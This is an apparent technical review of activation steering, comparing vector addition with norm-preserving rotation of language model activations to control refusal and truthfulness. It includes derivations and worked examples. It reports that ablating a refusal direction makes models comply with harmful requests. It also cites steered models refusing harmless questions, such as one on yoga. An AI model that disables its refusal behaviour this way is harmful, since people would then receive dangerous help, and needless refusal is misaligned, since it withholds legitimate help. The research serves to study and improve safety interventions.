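# Should safety interventions on language models treat activations as points on a sphere?

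## Activations, normalization and steering

Activation steering methods change how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. This list is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Steering edits the vector partway through the computation, and the later layers work from the edited version. Safety researchers use steering to make models refuse dangerous requests more reliably or answer more truthfully, and to study how models represent such behaviours.

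Researchers disagree about how to edit activations. Most methods add a fixed vector to the activation. Some newer ones rotate it instead, changing its direction but not its length, because transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them. If only direction matters, activations are in effect points on a sphere and should be edited and measured using spherical geometry.

In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both addition and rotation as ways to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refuse harmful requests more often. A second model judged its answers to 1,400 harmful prompts in seven categories. Without steering, the model responded safely 72.4% of the time. Plain addition of a vector raised that to 87.1%. Their own system, CAM-Steer, estimates from the activation how risky a prompt is and rotates the activation by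 an angle that depends on the estimate. It reached 92.7%. When they replaced the rotation with an addition and kept the rest of CAM-Steer, the figure fell to 83.6%.

It is unclear from this comparison how much of CAM-Steer's gain came from rotation. Plain addition did better than CAM-Steer's own additive variant, so the other parts of the method matter a good deal. A version of CAM-Steer that rotated by a fixed angle scored 88.1%, only a point above plain addition. CAM-Steer also did better at avoiding needless refusals, scoring 96.0% to plain addition's 85.0% on safe prompts from XSTest, a test set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But CAM-Steer has a gate that leaves most harmless prompts alone (on this model it intervened on under 4% of the inputs in six ordinary benchmarks), and plain addition has none, which could explain some of that difference.

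### The residual stream and RMSNorm

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, builds its activations by addition. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then contributes two more vectors. An attention block computes one from the token and those before it, and a feed-forward block computes the other from the token alone. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, write the activation after layer l as a plain sum:

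h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + … + a_l) + (m_1 + … + m_l)

Here h_0 is the embedding, the a terms are the attention outputs and the m terms are the feed-forward outputs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B it is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 layers, so the final activation is the embedding plus 64 contributions.

Any nonzero activation h can be split into its norm, ‖h‖, which is its Euclidean length, and its direction, u = h/‖h‖, which has length 1 and is therefore a point on the unit sphere. For example, the two-dimensional activation (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Doubling it to (6, 8) doubles the norm but doesn't change the direction.

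The norm tends to grow as the sum accumulates. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that activations had larger norms at deeper layers. Without some correction, later blocks would receive much larger inputs than earlier ones.

Most current open models correct for this with RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper replacement for LayerNorm, an older operation that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Its formula is

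RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = ‖h‖/√d

where d is the number of coordinates, g is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The division gives every activation the same length, √d. The gains then stretch some coordinates and shrink others.

In the two-dimensional example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). The root mean square of (6, 8) is twice as large, so dividing gives the same result and the original length is lost. Multiplying by gains of 1 and 0.5 then gives (0.85, 0.57), whose length is about 1.02. The activation (4, 3) has the same norm as (3, 4), but its output is (1.13, 0.42), with length 1.21. So the gains turn the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the length of the output depends on the direction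 of the input but not on its norm.

Measurements on Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues report an average activation norm of 12.1 before normalization, with a standard deviation of 3.2. After the first RMSNorm in each layer, the average was 29.5 and the standard deviation 0.6. Dividing by the root mean square alone would have produced a norm of 64, the square root of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so the learned gains shrink the normalized activations overall.

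In the usual design, the model applies RMSNorm before every attention block and every feed-forward block, and again after the last layer, before it converts the activation into scores for the next token. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, also applies normalization after each block. Each block receives a normalized copy of the activation, but the model adds the block's output to the original activation, which has not been normalized.

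### Finding a behaviour direction

To steer toward a behaviour, researchers first need a vector that tracks it. The common recipe is a difference of means. For refusal, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token, usually one just after the end of the user's instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. They then average each set and subtract:

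r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its norm gives a unit vector s, the refusal direction. Averaging removes much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and wording. It keeps whatever differs systematically between the two sets, which may include more than refusal. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or blunter, part of r will reflect those differences.

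The choice of prompts therefore matters. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed refusal vectors for Tülu-3-8B, an open model with public training data, from seven safety datasets. They used the same recipe and the same edit for every dataset, and took 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which some strength of steering flipped the model's response, averaged over steering toward refusal and away from it. The best dataset, which was part of the model's training mixture, gave 0.99, and the worst gave 0.73.

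The best-known application is from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each found one direction that largely mediated refusal. When they added the difference vector to the activations at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they instead prevented the models from representing the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Together the two tests support the claim that the direction causes refusal, which a difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts would not show on its own.

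The meaning of the direction is less clear. In an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same team cautioned that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human interpretation, and that the result might not hold for later models. Bodin and colleagues cite later work that found several refusal directions in one model, and other work in which models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. "Largely mediated by one direction" is probably best taken as a good first approximation for chat models of 2023 and 2024.

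Every layer and token position yields its own difference vector, so researchers must choose among them. Arditi and colleagues compared the vectors on a validation set by counting stock refusal phrases in the output. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, point out that this count misleads when a model refuses in unusual words. They instead chose the vector using two tests: how closely adding it aligned the direction of activations on harmless prompts with that of activations on harmful ones, and the corresponding test in reverse. This method matched the older one on standard models and also let them steer weakly aligned models toward safer behaviour with few extra false refusals. Their criterion compares angles and ignores lengths, so it uses a form of the spherical view to measure refusal, whatever edit is then made to the activations.

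### Editing along the direction

Given a unit vector s, additive steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αs

where the number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along s:

h′ = h − (h·s)s

Here h·s is the dot product, which measures how far h extends in the direction of s. Ablation has no strength setting to tune. Researchers often use it as a test. If removing the component changes a behaviour, the model was relying on that component.

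Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe the effect of such edits with a concept score,

c = (h·s)/‖h‖

which is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the behaviour direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Scaling h up or down does not change it.

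Adding αs to an activation changes both its length and its score. Suppose an activation has norm 10 and lies at right angles to s, so that its score is 0. Adding 5s lengthens it to about 11.2 and raises the score to 0.45. If the activation's norm is 50 instead, adding 5s lengthens it only to about 50.2 and raises the score to 0.10. The same α therefore turns short activations much more than long ones. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) make this a main objection to addition. They argue that because norms grow with depth, a strength that suits one layer can be far too weak or too strong at another.

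Ablation also changes the length. It sets the score to 0 and multiplies the norm by √(1 − c²), so an activation with a score of 0.6 loses a fifth of its length. Norm-preserving steering avoids both changes in length by rotating h toward or away from s.

The value of an edit depends on what else it breaks, and papers in this area often report three measures. TruthfulQA measures how far a model favours true answers to questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Researchers use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, to check that an edited model still has its general knowledge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

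TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice form, scored from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, and an open-ended form, in which judge models rate free answers for truth and informativeness. Steering can improve one score and worsen the other. Aparin and Gaintseva divide the edited model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages by the unedited model's, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. Their MMLU check uses only 300 questions, which gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of nearly three points, so small differences in any one run could be due to chance.

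### Three positions

Vu and Nguyen argue that steering should rotate activations while keeping their norm fixed, and so do You, Deng and Chen (2026) in *Spherical Steering*. Both teams reason from RMSNorm that if the network discards length before every block, an edit should change only direction, and changing the length risks causing problems with no benefit.

The second position is to keep adding vectors. Much of its appeal is simplicity, but there is also a geometric argument for it. Bodin and colleagues prove that the difference of means points along the shortest route from compliance to refusal if activations form an elliptical cloud and a flat boundary, at right angles to one of the cloud's axes, divides the two behaviours. Under these assumptions the shortest route is a straight line, so steering does not need to follow an arc.

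Aparin and Gaintseva take a third view, that engineers should choose angle and norm separately. They agree with advocates of rotation that concepts lie mainly in direction, but they don't think steering should always preserve the original norm, because modestly increasing it made strongly steered models more stable in their experiments.

Experiments can settle much of this. They can test whether a network that uses RMSNorm throughout is really unaffected by the norm of the residual stream, given that each block adds its output to the unnormalized activation. They can also test whether activations lie near a sphere and whether their lengths carry information. The pressing question for engineers is whether rotating activations reduces capabilities less than adding a vector with the same effect on refusal. The remaining disagreements are about whether statistics designed for points on a sphere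 estimate a behaviour direction better than a difference of means does, and whether they better distinguish a real direction from an accident of the sample.

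## The case for rotating activations at fixed norm

The argument for rotation starts from RMSNorm and has five steps:

1. RMSNorm removes an activation's length before any attention or feed-forward block receives it.
2. Models encode behaviours such as refusal in the direction of an activation.
3. Adding a vector changes the length along with the direction, by an amount that differs from token to token.
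4. An activation of unusual length is unlike those the model processed in training, and later layers may handle it badly.
5. Steering should therefore turn activations and leave their length alone.

Vu and Nguyen state the conclusion in a heading on their conference poster, "Interventions should be norm-preserving". You et al. compare the edit to turning a compass needle, which changes its direction but not its length.

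Some measurements support the claim about direction. Vu and Nguyen normalized activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and projected them onto the refusal direction at each layer. The average projections for harmful and harmless prompts had opposite signs. Vu and Nguyen also cite earlier work in which simple classifiers detected concepts more accurately from normalized activations than from raw ones.

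The main evidence that unusual norms cause trouble comes from *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024), one of the first papers to propose rotation. Pham and Nguyen measured norms in every layer of Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and found that activations in the same layer had roughly the same norm, whether the text was a good answer or a bad one. They call this magnitude consistency and think any edit should preserve it. However, their plots use a logarithmic scale, which makes a spread of 25% look small.

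Pham and Nguyen then tested an additive method called Inference-Time Intervention, which edits the outputs of selected attention heads. At its recommended strength of 15, it barely changed activation norms in Llama2-7B-Chat and altered whether the model correctly answered 8.6% of TruthfulQA questions. At a strength of 200, the norms changed much more and the figure rose to 34.2%, but more answers went from true to false than the reverse. They attribute this to the change in norm. But a stronger addition also rotates the activations further, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of norm from that of angle.

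There is also some tension within the argument. If RMSNorm removed all trace of length, an unusual length could do no harm, because no block would receive it. Vu and Nguyen themselves write that normalization makes any earlier edit "effectively norm-preserving". Length would have to matter by some other route, most obviously through the unnormalized residual stream, where lengthening an activation makes every later block's contribution relatively smaller.

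Pham and Nguyen make a milder argument. They take an activation's direction to carry its meaning and its magnitude to carry its intensity, so the reason to preserve magnitude is to avoid changing the intensity by accident.

### What addition does to length

The change in norm under additive steering follows from expanding a square:

‖h + αs‖² = (h + αs)·(h + αs) = ‖h‖² + 2α(s·h) + α²

The last term is just α² because s has length 1. Dividing by ‖h‖² and taking the square root gives the relative change that You and colleagues hold against addition. In terms of the concept score c, it is

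‖h + αs‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2ac + a²), where a = α/‖h‖

Suppose an activation h has norm 100 and a concept score of 0.1, so s·h is 10. Adding 50s gives a squared norm of 10,000 + 1,000 + 2,500 = 13,500, so the norm rises to about 116. The component along s rises from 10 to 60, so the new concept score is 60/116, or about 0.52.

The effect depends on a token's starting score as well as its norm. Here is what adding 50s does to five activations, starting with the one above:

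| Norm before | Score before | Norm after | Score after | Angle turned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 116 | 0.52 | 25° |
| 30 | 0.1 | 61 | 0.87 | 55° |
| 400 | 0.1 | 408 | 0.22 | 7° |
| 100 | 0.6 | 136 | 0.81 | 17° |
| 100 | −0.6 | 81 | −0.12 | 30° |

The last activation gets shorter, because it starts out pointing away from s and the addition cancels part of it.

The formula gives the exact change for any token, so "unpredictable" is a little unfair. The problem is using one fixed α for all tokens. A program could instead compute a separate α for each token to reach a chosen concept score, which would fix the uneven turning but not the change in length.

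One choice of α, −2(s·h), does preserve the norm, because it makes the two extra terms in the formula cancel. The edited activation is then h − 2(s·h)s, the mirror image of h in the flat boundary perpendicular to s. For the last activation in the table, this α is 120, and the edit changes the score from −0.6 to 0.6.

### Turning an activation toward a direction

Pham and Nguyen build their method on this reflection, known as a Householder transformation. Ideally, they would rotate each undesirable activation to where its desirable counterpart would lie. But computing a full rotation matrix between two vectors with thousands of coordinates is slow, and storing a matrix for every activation would take too much GPU memory. So they reflect each activation and then correct its angle.

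Each edited layer has two small components, trained on questions paired with a correct and an incorrect answer. One is a linear probe, which classifies an activation by whether its dot product with a learned weight vector w is positive. The probe has no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin and its classification depends only on the activation's direction. The other is a four-layer network that predicts an angle between 0° and 180°. Its target for an incorrect answer's activation is the angle to the matching correct answer's activation, and its target for a correct answer's activation is zero.

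They edit the five layers where the probes are most accurate. While the model runs, activations that the probe classes as desirable pass through unchanged. For each of the others, with s = w/‖w‖, the method computes the reflection

h_ref = h − 2(s·h)s

and the angle γ₂ between h and h_ref. If the network predicts an angle γ₁, the edited activation is

h′ = [sin γ₁ / sin γ₂] h_ref + [sin(γ₂ − γ₁) / sin γ₂] h

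This turns h by γ₁ in the direction of its reflection and keeps the original length. For example, an activation with a score of −0.3 lies 107° from s. Its reflection lies 73° from s, so γ₂ is about 35°. If the network predicts a turn of 60°, the activation ends up 47° from s, with a score of 0.68.

Most of the method's effect comes from the predicted angle. When Pham and Nguyen kept the reflection but dropped the predicted angle, all three models stayed within a point of their unedited TruthfulQA accuracy. This makes sense geometrically, because a reflection moves an activation only as far past the boundary as it started behind it, so an activation that starts near the boundary barely turns.

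You and colleagues do without training. Their direction s is a difference of means, computed from the last token of each question together with a correct or an incorrect answer. During generation, Spherical Steering takes each token's activation h at the selected layers and does the following:

1. Record the norm ‖h‖ and the direction u = h/‖h‖.
2. Find the angle between the activation and the behaviour direction, θ = arccos(s·u).
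3. Move u a fraction t of the way toward s along the great circle through both, which is the shortest path on the sphere.
4. Multiply the result by ‖h‖ to restore the original length.

The third step uses a formula from computer graphics known as slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation:

u′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] u + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] s

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points exactly along s. You et al. set t separately for each token, using a gate that steers only when the activation points far enough toward the unwanted behaviour.

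The earlier activation with norm 100 and score 0.1 lies 84.3° from s. With t = 0.3, it turns 25.3° toward s, which raises its score to 0.52 and leaves its norm at 100. An activation with norm 30 and the same starting score would also end at 0.52, whereas adding 50s raised its score to 0.87. The starting angle still matters, since the same t takes a score of 0.6 to 0.80 and a score of −0.6 to 0.02.

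Addition also gave this token a score of 0.52, and the two results are nearly the same vector apart from their length. Multiplying out the slerp formula gives h′ = 0.861h + 42.9s. Addition gives h + 50s, which becomes 0.861h + 43.0s when rescaled from norm 116 back to 100. Slerp is thus equivalent to adding a multiple of s whose size depends on the token, then rescaling.

Vu and Nguyen prove this in general. They split h into a part along s and a part h⊥ at right angles to it. Addition changes only the first part, so the new angle θ′ between the activation and s satisfies

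tan θ′ = ‖h⊥‖ / (s·h + α)

Once the norm is restored, the whole edit rotates h in the plane that contains h and s. Directional ablation rotates h until it is 90° from s. Addition can rotate h toward s or −s but never past either, so the angle of rotation is less than 180°. Vu and Nguyen conclude that both older methods are less flexible special cases of steering by rotation.

I think this result weakens the case for rotation as much as it supports it.

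RMSNorm restores the norm before every block, so a block receives the same input from an addition as from a rotation that ends in the same direction. Consistent with this, Vu and Nguyen's own comparison found that addition and rotation changed refusal almost equally in six models when both methods were tuned and confined to the plane of h and s. Rotation's remaining advantages are that its strength is easier to set and that it avoids any effects of changing the activation's length inside the residual stream.

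### Turning within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen recommend a version of Angular Steering that uses one fixed plane for the whole model instead of the plane of h and s. They give three reasons. Earlier work suggests that behaviour directions are similar across layers, so one plane may serve for all of them. The plane of h and s contains the activation itself, including whatever other features dominate it. A fixed plane also lets them compute most of the rotation in advance.

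To find the plane, they record activations after every normalization layer, two per transformer block, and compute a difference of means at each point to get a candidate direction. The first axis, b₁, is the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. To get the second axis, b₂, they take the first principal component of all the candidates, which is the direction along which the candidates vary most, then subtract its component along b₁ and normalize the result.

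An activation has coordinates p = b₁·h and q = b₂·h in this plane, and its shadow on the plane has length ρ = √(p² + q²). Angular Steering moves the shadow to a target angle θ, measured from b₁:

(p, q) → (ρ cos θ, ρ sin θ)

The rotation leaves every component outside the plane unchanged, whereas slerp shrinks every component perpendicular to s by the same factor, 0.861 in the example above. Vu and Nguyen also offer an adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if p is positive, meaning that the activation already leans toward the behaviour direction.

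However, a fixed plane limits the concept score. Rotation preserves the length ρ of the activation's projection onto the plane, so the score along b₁ can never exceed ρ/‖h‖. For example, two activations with norm 100 and in-plane coordinates (10, 30) and (10, 5) both have a score of 0.1. Rotating them to θ = 0 raises the first score to 0.32 but the second only to 0.11. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticize the method for this in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, arguing that a fixed plane makes it hard to reach a specified score.

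Vu and Nguyen also apply Angular Steering in an unusual place, after each normalization layer. They edit the copy of the activation that the next block receives and leave the residual stream unchanged. The edited copy isn't normalized again before it enters the block, so any change in length would reach the block. The case for keeping the norm fixed is therefore stronger here than for edits to the residual stream.

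However, rotating a vector at constant length at this point can take it off the surface where normalized activations lie, because the learned gains have already stretched that surface from a sphere into an ellipsoid. In the earlier two-dimensional example, rotating the shorter normalized vector into the direction of the longer one leaves its length at 1.02, whereas RMSNorm would produce a length of 1.21 in that direction. The error is probably small in practice, because lengths varied little after normalization in Llama-3-8B.

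### Does Angular Steering preserve the norm?

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, claim that the formula Vu and Nguyen use in practice does not preserve the norm, and that this distorts activations and makes small models produce incoherent text. Their proof considers θ = 0, where the rotation should do nothing. Because the formula still changes almost every activation, they conclude that it also changes the norm.

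Rotating an activation within the steering plane can change its direction without changing its length. If the activation's projection onto the plane has length ρ, rotating the projection to angle θ gives it a squared length of ρ²(cos²θ + sin²θ) = ρ², and the part outside the plane stays the same. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4, 12), with the first two coordinates in the steering plane. Its projection has length 5, so setting θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 12), which has length 13, as the original does.

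The mistake comes from reading θ as the amount of rotation, when in this formula it is the target angle, measured from b₁. Setting θ to zero points the activation's projection onto the plane of b₁ and b₂ along b₁, so the activation should change unless its projection already points that way. The published formula preserves the norm whenever b₁ and b₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. Faulty code or rounding could still change the norm, but the proof doesn't show that either happened.

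Dang and Ngo's replacement turns the shadow by a fixed angle φ from wherever it starts:

(p, q) → (p cos φ − q sin φ, p sin φ + q cos φ)

Whether a method turns activations to a target angle or by a fixed angle may matter more than what it does to their norm. For example, turning (3, 4, 12) and (4, 3, 12) to angle zero in the plane of the first two coordinates sends both to (5, 0, 12), which erases the difference between them, while turning both by the same angle in that plane keeps them distinct.

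Selective Steering also edits fewer layers. Dang and Ngo found that in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, activations for harmful and harmless prompts both project close to zero on the chosen direction, and separate to opposite sides only in the middle layers. Their method rotates activations only in layers where the average projections of the two groups have opposite signs. It did better than Angular Steering in their tests, particularly on small models. If the code matched the published formulas, both methods preserve the norm, so the improvement must come from the choice of layers or from rotating by a fixed angle instead of to a target angle.

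### Larger subspaces and chosen scores

A plane may be too small if refusal involves several directions. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, extend rotation to a subspace with n dimensions. Their edit is

h′ = h + B(Q − I)Bᵀh

where I is the identity matrix. The n columns of B have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which makes B a point on what mathematicians call a Stiefel manifold. Multiplying h by Bᵀ gives its n coordinates in the subspace, the n × n matrix Q rotates them, and B maps the change back to the full space. The rest of the activation passes through unchanged, so the norm stays exactly the same.

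Bunin and colleagues learn both B and Q by gradient descent instead of starting from a refusal direction. Their objective rewards the desired answers and penalizes changes to the model's output on unrelated prompts. To strengthen refusal, they use refusals as the desired answers. Each training step returns B and Q to the set of valid rotations, so the constraint holds throughout training. Bunin and colleagues describe earlier rotation methods as the case n = 2. This fits Selective Steering exactly, but in Spherical Steering and Householder pseudo-rotation the plane changes with every activation, so no single B describes them.

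Nguyen and colleagues keep a single behaviour direction but look for the activation that does the least damage among all those with the original norm and a chosen concept score. On a globe with s at the north pole, choosing a concept score fixes the latitude. Slerp takes the shortest route to that latitude, which is due north. Their method, COAST, can also move east or west along the latitude to a point with fewer side effects.

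To measure side effects, they look at how much the edit changes the activation along directions other than s. With h scaled to length 1 and x as the edited activation, COAST minimizes

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from a reference text. This makes movement costly along directions in which the model's activations are usually large. COAST begins at the slerp point and takes small steps along the latitude, each of which lowers the cost and leaves the norm and the score unchanged.

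Nguyen and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving an activation differs by direction because activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more along some directions than others. If every direction carried the same penalty, COAST would stop where it started, and slerp would be the best possible edit. COAST's practical gain over slerp looks small so far. On all four models tested, the two methods' averages for steering success and accuracy were within about two points of each other.

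They also report that their Σ-based measure of edit size predicts harm. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But they obtained those data points by varying the steering strength, which both increases the measure and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure of edit size might have correlated as strongly, so the result is weak evidence for this particular choice of Σ.

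### What each method holds fixed

All six methods preserve the length of the vector they edit, but they differ in what else they keep constant from one token to the next:

| Method | Where the activation turns | Held fixed across tokens | Varies between tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | Plane of the activation and a probe direction | The probe direction | Angle turned and final score |
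| Spherical Steering | Plane of the activation and the behaviour direction | The behaviour direction; the gate sets the fraction turned | Angle turned and final score |
| Angular Steering | One plane for the whole model | Final angle within the plane | Angle turned and final score |
| Selective Steering | The same kind of plane, in selected layers | Angle turned within the plane | Final score |
| Stiefel-constrained rotation | A learned subspace for each layer | The learned rotation | Final position in the subspace |
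| COAST | Anywhere on the sphere | Final concept score | Angle turned |

Only COAST directly controls the concept score, though Slerp can do so if it stops at a chosen score. Nguyen et al. use Slerp this way as a baseline, but the version in You et al. turns each activation by a fraction of its starting angle. "30 degrees" therefore means different things in different methods, and none corresponds to a fixed α in additive steering. A fair test of whether preserving the norm helps would compare a rotation with an addition that brings each token to the same concept score, so that the results differ only in length.

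## The case for addition, for setting angle and norm separately, and for other shapes

Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, and later blocks are trained to use the running sum. A steering vector is added to that sum just as a block's output is. No part of the network rotates the whole residual stream, so rotation is a less natural edit than addition.

Advocates of addition can also cite RMSNorm, which removes any change an added vector makes to the activation's length before the next block receives it. Advocates of the spherical view can reply that a fixed α turns some activations more than others, and that the extra length stays in the residual stream.

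### Combining edits

Additions are easy to combine because their order doesn't matter. Suppose an activation and two behaviour directions, s and t, are all at right angles to one another. Rotating the activation 45° toward s and then 45° toward t gives a concept score of 0.50 for s and 0.71 for t. Reversing the order swaps the scores. Adding equal multiples of s and t gives equal scores in either order. This convenience isn't decisive, because an engineer could instead rotate once toward the sum of s and t.

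Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove a stronger result about side effects. In its last step, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with each token's output vector and turns the results into probabilities. The log-odds between "king" and "queen" are therefore the dot product of the activation with the difference between the two words' output vectors. If a steering vector is at right angles to the output-vector differences that express another concept, adding any amount of it leaves that concept's log-odds unchanged.

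They tested this on LLaMA-2 7B. Adding a male-to-female vector to the final activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. Across their test prompts, adding the same vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

A rotation would not have this property, because it shrinks the rest of the activation, which pulls the log-odds of every other concept toward zero. But this favours addition only after the last normalization. Steering usually edits the residual stream much earlier, where the next RMSNorm shrinks the rest of a lengthened activation by the same proportion as a rotation would.

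The vectors also overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more concepts than that, adding one concept's vector must disturb some others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from this limit in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They treat the difference between a prompt's current activation and one that would express the target concept as a sum of many overlapping concept vectors. That difference is the axis of a cylinder around the prompt. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will usually point somewhat away from the axis, and some of these deviations help activate the concept while others suppress it.

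Gao and colleagues argue that engineers can compute the size of the deviation but cannot infer which deviations help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. This would explain why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. Rotation has the same problem if it uses the same averaged direction.

### The shortest path to a boundary

The geometric argument for addition is the shortest-route proof by Bodin and colleagues, which relies on symmetry. If the cloud of activations is elliptical and the flat boundary is at right angles to one of the cloud's axes, every activation has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of that axis. An activation and its mirror image lie on the same side of the boundary, so they belong to the same behaviour, and averaging the activations for that behaviour cancels everything except the position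 along the axis. The mean for each behaviour therefore lies on the axis, and the difference between the two means is at right angles to the boundary.

That makes it the shortest way across the boundary. An activation 10 units away needs a step of length 10 in this direction, but one of length 20 in a direction 60° from it.

The assumptions are fairly strong. If refusals and compliant answers form two separate clusters, the cloud isn't elliptical and the proof doesn't apply. The shortest step also may not have the fewest side effects.

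Proponents of the spherical view would object to measuring the step in a straight line. Suppose the boundary lies where the second coordinate equals 6. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) are on opposite sides of it, yet RMSNorm turns both into the same vector, so the next block processes them identically. The objection disappears if the boundary passes through the origin, because an activation's side then depends only on its direction. But then the shortest straight step and the shortest rotation reach the boundary at points in the same direction from the origin, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

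### How much length ablation removes

Directional ablation removes a component of length rc from an activation of norm r, so by Pythagoras' theorem it multiplies the norm by √(1 − c²), which is usually very close to 1.

The fraction of length that ablation removes depends on the square of the score, so it is small when the score is small. Ablation removes 0.5% of the length at a score of 0.1, 5% at 0.3 and 13% at 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction unrelated to the activation typically has a score of around 1/64, and ablating it removes about 0.01%. Restoring the lost length afterwards would turn the ablation into a rotation to 90°, but at ordinary scores there is very little length to restore.

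Ablation and addition also use the refusal vector differently. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that Arditi's team normalized the vector before ablation but added it at its full length, so its magnitude affected only the addition result. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but think that neither one establishes the combined conclusion that there is a single refusal direction.

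### Two settings instead of one

The strength of an additive edit is hard to interpret from α alone. Yao and colleagues point out that one well-known additive method adjusts its vectors to a common length across behaviours, while another leaves each vector at the length the sampled activations gave it. The same α therefore means different things in the two methods. Aparin and Gaintseva propose replacing α with two numbers, the edited activation's target concept score and the factor by which its norm should change.

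They begin by splitting the activation into two parts:

h = r(cs + √(1 − c²) v)

Here r is the norm, c is the current concept score, γ is the target score, and v is the unit vector pointing along the part of the activation perpendicular to s.

Matched addition still adds a multiple of s, but it computes a separate α for each token. Adding αs changes only the part along s:

h + αs = (rc + α)s + r√(1 − c²) v

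For the result to have a score of γ, its two parts must be in the ratio γ to √(1 − γ²). Solving for α gives

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For example, to go from a score of 0.1 to 0.5, an activation with norm 30 needs an α of 14, one with norm 100 needs 47, and one with norm 400 needs 190. Choosing α for each activation removes the uneven turning that a fixed α causes. Directional ablation is matched addition with the target score γ set to zero, which gives α = −rc.

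The alternative is to rotate to the target score and then multiply by a norm scale, β:

h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

A β of 1 preserves the norm, and a β of 1.2 makes the activation 20% longer. Changing β does not affect the direction.

It is also the same direction that matched addition produces, since both results combine s and v in the ratio γ to √(1 − γ²). The two edits can therefore differ only in length. Matched addition leaves the part along v at its original length, r√(1 − c²). In the finished activation, that part must also equal the new norm times √(1 − γ²). Equating the two gives

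new norm / old norm = √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²))

So matched addition is a rotation whose norm scale depends on the starting and target scores. If the activation starts near a score of zero, the lengths are:

| Target score | Norm after matched addition, as a multiple of the original | Share of everything orthogonal to s that a norm-preserving rotation keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
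| 0.7 | 1.40 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 44% |

If the norm is fixed, a longer component along s leaves less length for everything else the activation encodes, including the topic of the conversation and the grammar of the current sentence. The last column shows the size of this effect. At a target score of 0.7, rotation shrinks everything else to 71% of its former size, while matched addition leaves it unchanged and increases the norm.

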